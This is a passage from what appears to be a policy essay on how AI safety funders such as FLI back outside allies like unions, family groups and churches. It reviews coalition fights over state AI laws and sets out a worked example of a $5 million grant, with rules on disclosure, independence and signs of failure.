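The teachers' union, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and SAG-AFTRA don't appear in these lists. FLI could still have paid them, because its list for 2025 shows only some of its grants. But large unions with their own dues had little need for FLI's money, so it is hard to dismiss their support as bought.

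The grants came before the declaration, so they could have influenced who signed it. But the Institute for Family Studies had worked on children and technology for years, and it probably would have supported much of the text anyway. In March 2026 it joined eight other groups, including the Heritage Foundation, in the Alliance for a Better Future. *Pro-family coalition launches to shield children from AI dangers* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026) reports that the alliance plans to spend at least $10 million this year on AI safeguards for children, workers and the country. The institute's work beyond its grant shows some commitment of its own.

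FLI could have made the payments easier to see. Its press release lists the Institute for Family Studies as a supporter without mentioning the grant, and FLI's page for that grant is dated July 17, 2026, four months after the release. Another grantee, the Institute for Security and Technology, disclosed its funding more clearly. Its *IST and AI and Faith Launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* names FLI and the grant program that supports the work.

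The number of signers is a poor measure of how broad the support is. Some of the organizations are tiny companies, a few are listed twice, and at least 15 of the individual signers work for FLI. One union whose members have voted on the text would broaden the support more than a hundred of these signers do.

### Where allies worked together, and where they could split

The strongest evidence that unusual allies can win is a 2025 vote in Congress. Some Republicans had proposed a provision barring states from regulating AI for ten years. Republican governors, attorneys general from both parties, children's advocates, unions and musicians all objected, and in July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. AI safety groups opposed it too, but they could hardly have produced that result alone. Most of the other opponents were defending laws they already cared about, and the governors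 and attorneys general didn't need grants to do so.

The same fight showed how opponents can divide such an alliance. Shortly before the vote, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with exemptions for laws that protect children and artists, but she soon abandoned the deal because she thought its protections were too weak. A deal with stronger protections might have let parents and musicians keep their laws while states lost the power to regulate severe risks. President Trump tried something similar that December, when he asked for a federal law that would override many state AI laws but spare those on child safety.

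Encode, the Secure AI Project and a California affiliate of the Economic Security Project sponsored California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025. The affiliate had already sponsored an AI safety bill in 2024, before the Future of Life Institute's outreach grants, so those grants didn't create the affiliate's interest in the subject.

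Two weeks later Newsom vetoed the children's bill sponsored by Common Sense Media and a bill unions wanted, which would have limited employers' use of AI to discipline or fire workers. He signed other child safety bills the same day, including SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots. Still, the AI safety groups had won their law while some potential allies had lost their bills. Those allies may reasonably ask for help with their own bills before they help with the next bill on severe risks.

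### What a funder could get wrong

A coalition with parents in it could easily win the kind of small early law that Teles and Schmitt warned advocacy funders about. In March 2026 Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida directed state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counselors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. The work may help families, and it gives FLI a relationship with an important Republican, but it doesn't reduce the chance that a company will lose control of a powerful system.

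Allies may also want conflicting laws. The Project Liberty Institute signed the declaration but added that some provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration." Humanity AI prioritizes projects that use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That is a preference about tools, not laws, but nobody can recall such a model once people have copied it, so the two camps could disagree over a law requiring developers to be able to shut down their systems.

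Grants to unions could make AI safety look more partisan. The Bull Moose Project already portrays the field's donors as a Democratic machine, and American teachers' unions give overwhelmingly to Democrats. Grants to conservative groups partly counter that charge, but progressive allies may object to the recipients' other positions. A foundation can fund groups on both sides for AI work without asking either to defend the other.

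Another risk is that a group paid to sign a statement may do little else to support it. The Dossier alleges that employees of an AI safety group created Humans First, one of the declaration's signers. Two members of a child safety coalition left when they learned that OpenAI was funding it. A group that endorses a statement for a grant can easily withdraw if a larger donor or a board member objects.

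Under Paul Brest's test of expected return, a foundation would compare an allied group with the best research or lobbying group it could fund instead. Five million dollars would cover about seven weeks of Coefficient's current grant to Redwood Research. The same sum could pay for several organizers for years in a union with no one working on AI. The organizers wouldn't necessarily achieve more, but the first few people working on a subject usually make a bigger difference than a few more on a large staff. By the same reasoning, a conservative alliance that already has $10 million is a weaker candidate than a church federation that has no money for this work.

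An AI safety foundation should probably spend some of its policy money on groups outside the field, but only on those that already have members and want some of the same laws. It should also start early, unlike the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's Tobacco Policy Change program, which brought in new communities after the movement had set its main goals.

### How to decide on a $5 million grant

Suppose a foundation has $5 million to spend over three years and six groups apply. One is a union, which takes its grant through an affiliated public charity. The other recipients are also public charities.

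| Applicant | Members before the grant | What it already wants | Yearly budget | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses' union charity | 60,000 | Testing and liability for hospital AI | $7 million | $700,000 a year |
| Church federation | 900 congregations | Transparency and testing | $4 million | $400,000 a year |
| Conservative family group | 40,000 | Liability and testing for chatbots | $3 million | $300,000 a year |
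| Parents' network | 25,000 | Liability and transparency | $1.5 million | $150,000 a year |
| Illustrators' guild | 8,000 | Disclosure of training data | $2 million | $100,000 once, for a joint project |
| New citizens' alliance | None | The foundation's own list | None | No grant |

The four main grants cost $4.65 million over three years. With the guild's $100,000, that leaves $250,000 to find out whether the grants worked.

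The foundation should check that a potential ally already has members by asking how they join, what they pay and how they choose leaders, then calling a few local branches. The citizens' alliance agrees with the foundation on everything, but it has no members for a legislator to hear from. This test disadvantages people who haven't organized yet, such as many freelance workers. A funder who wants to help them organize should treat that as a separate, slower job.

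Staff should read what each group published before it heard about the money, to see how far its demands overlap with the foundation's. The four main recipients each wanted at least two of liability, transparency and testing, and opposed none of them. The foundation should also ask each group which AI laws it would fight. The guild mainly wants to stop companies from training AI on its members' drawings, so a small project on disclosing training data suits it better than general support.

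The OpenAI Foundation expects to give no more than 10 percent of a recipient's annual budget, according to Opportunity Desk (2026). That limit is also sensible for AI safety funders supporting groups outside the field. If a nurses' charity with a $7 million budget refused a foundation's demand and lost a $700,000 grant, it would have to make cuts but could keep operating.

**Freedom to disagree.** The foundation should promise in the grant letter to pay on fixed dates, whether or not the group signs a statement or supports a bill. The letter should also let the group publicly criticize the foundation and oppose its other grantees. The grant should be for general support, with no agreement about lobbying, which also keeps the foundation within the tax rules.

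**Disclosure.** The foundation should publish each grant within a month. The groups should name the foundation on their websites, in letters to legislators about AI, and beside their names on any joint statement. A group that thinks its members would object to the funder should find out whether they do before taking the money.

By the end of the second year, at least a quarter of the money for each group's AI work should come from outside the foundation. For the nurses, that means about $233,000 a year alongside the foundation's $700,000. Dues would be the best source, because they show that members care. Humanity AI could also help. Its co-chair, Omidyar Network (2025), already has some contact with this coalition through its chief executive, who signed the declaration.

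### What would count against the grant after two years

The foundation should write down the signs of failure before it makes the first payment, and pay someone outside the field to check for them. These results would count against renewing a group's grant:

- Fewer than a third of its local branches, chosen at random, have discussed AI. The work then belongs to a few employees and not to the members.
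- It accepts an exemption for its own members and stops supporting the rest of a bill.
- No legislator outside the foundation's usual contacts can describe anything the group did about AI.
- Nobody else pays for a quarter of its AI work.
- Its demands have moved toward the foundation's, in the foundation's words, without any vote or debate among its members.
- Similar groups that received no grant have done about as much.

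The last comparison will be rough because the foundation chose the groups it thought most promising. The foundation could improve it by tracking two or three applicants it almost funded.

A failed bill shouldn't by itself count heavily against a grant, since one election can defeat good work. Publicly disagreeing with the foundation shouldn't count against a group either. If the nurses oppose one of the foundation's favorite bills and still bring 200 members to a hearing on testing, the grant is working.

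If two or more of the signs appear, the foundation should tell the group that the third year's payment will be the last. The foundation has already promised the money for that year, so the group will have twelve months to find another funder or move its AI staff to other work.
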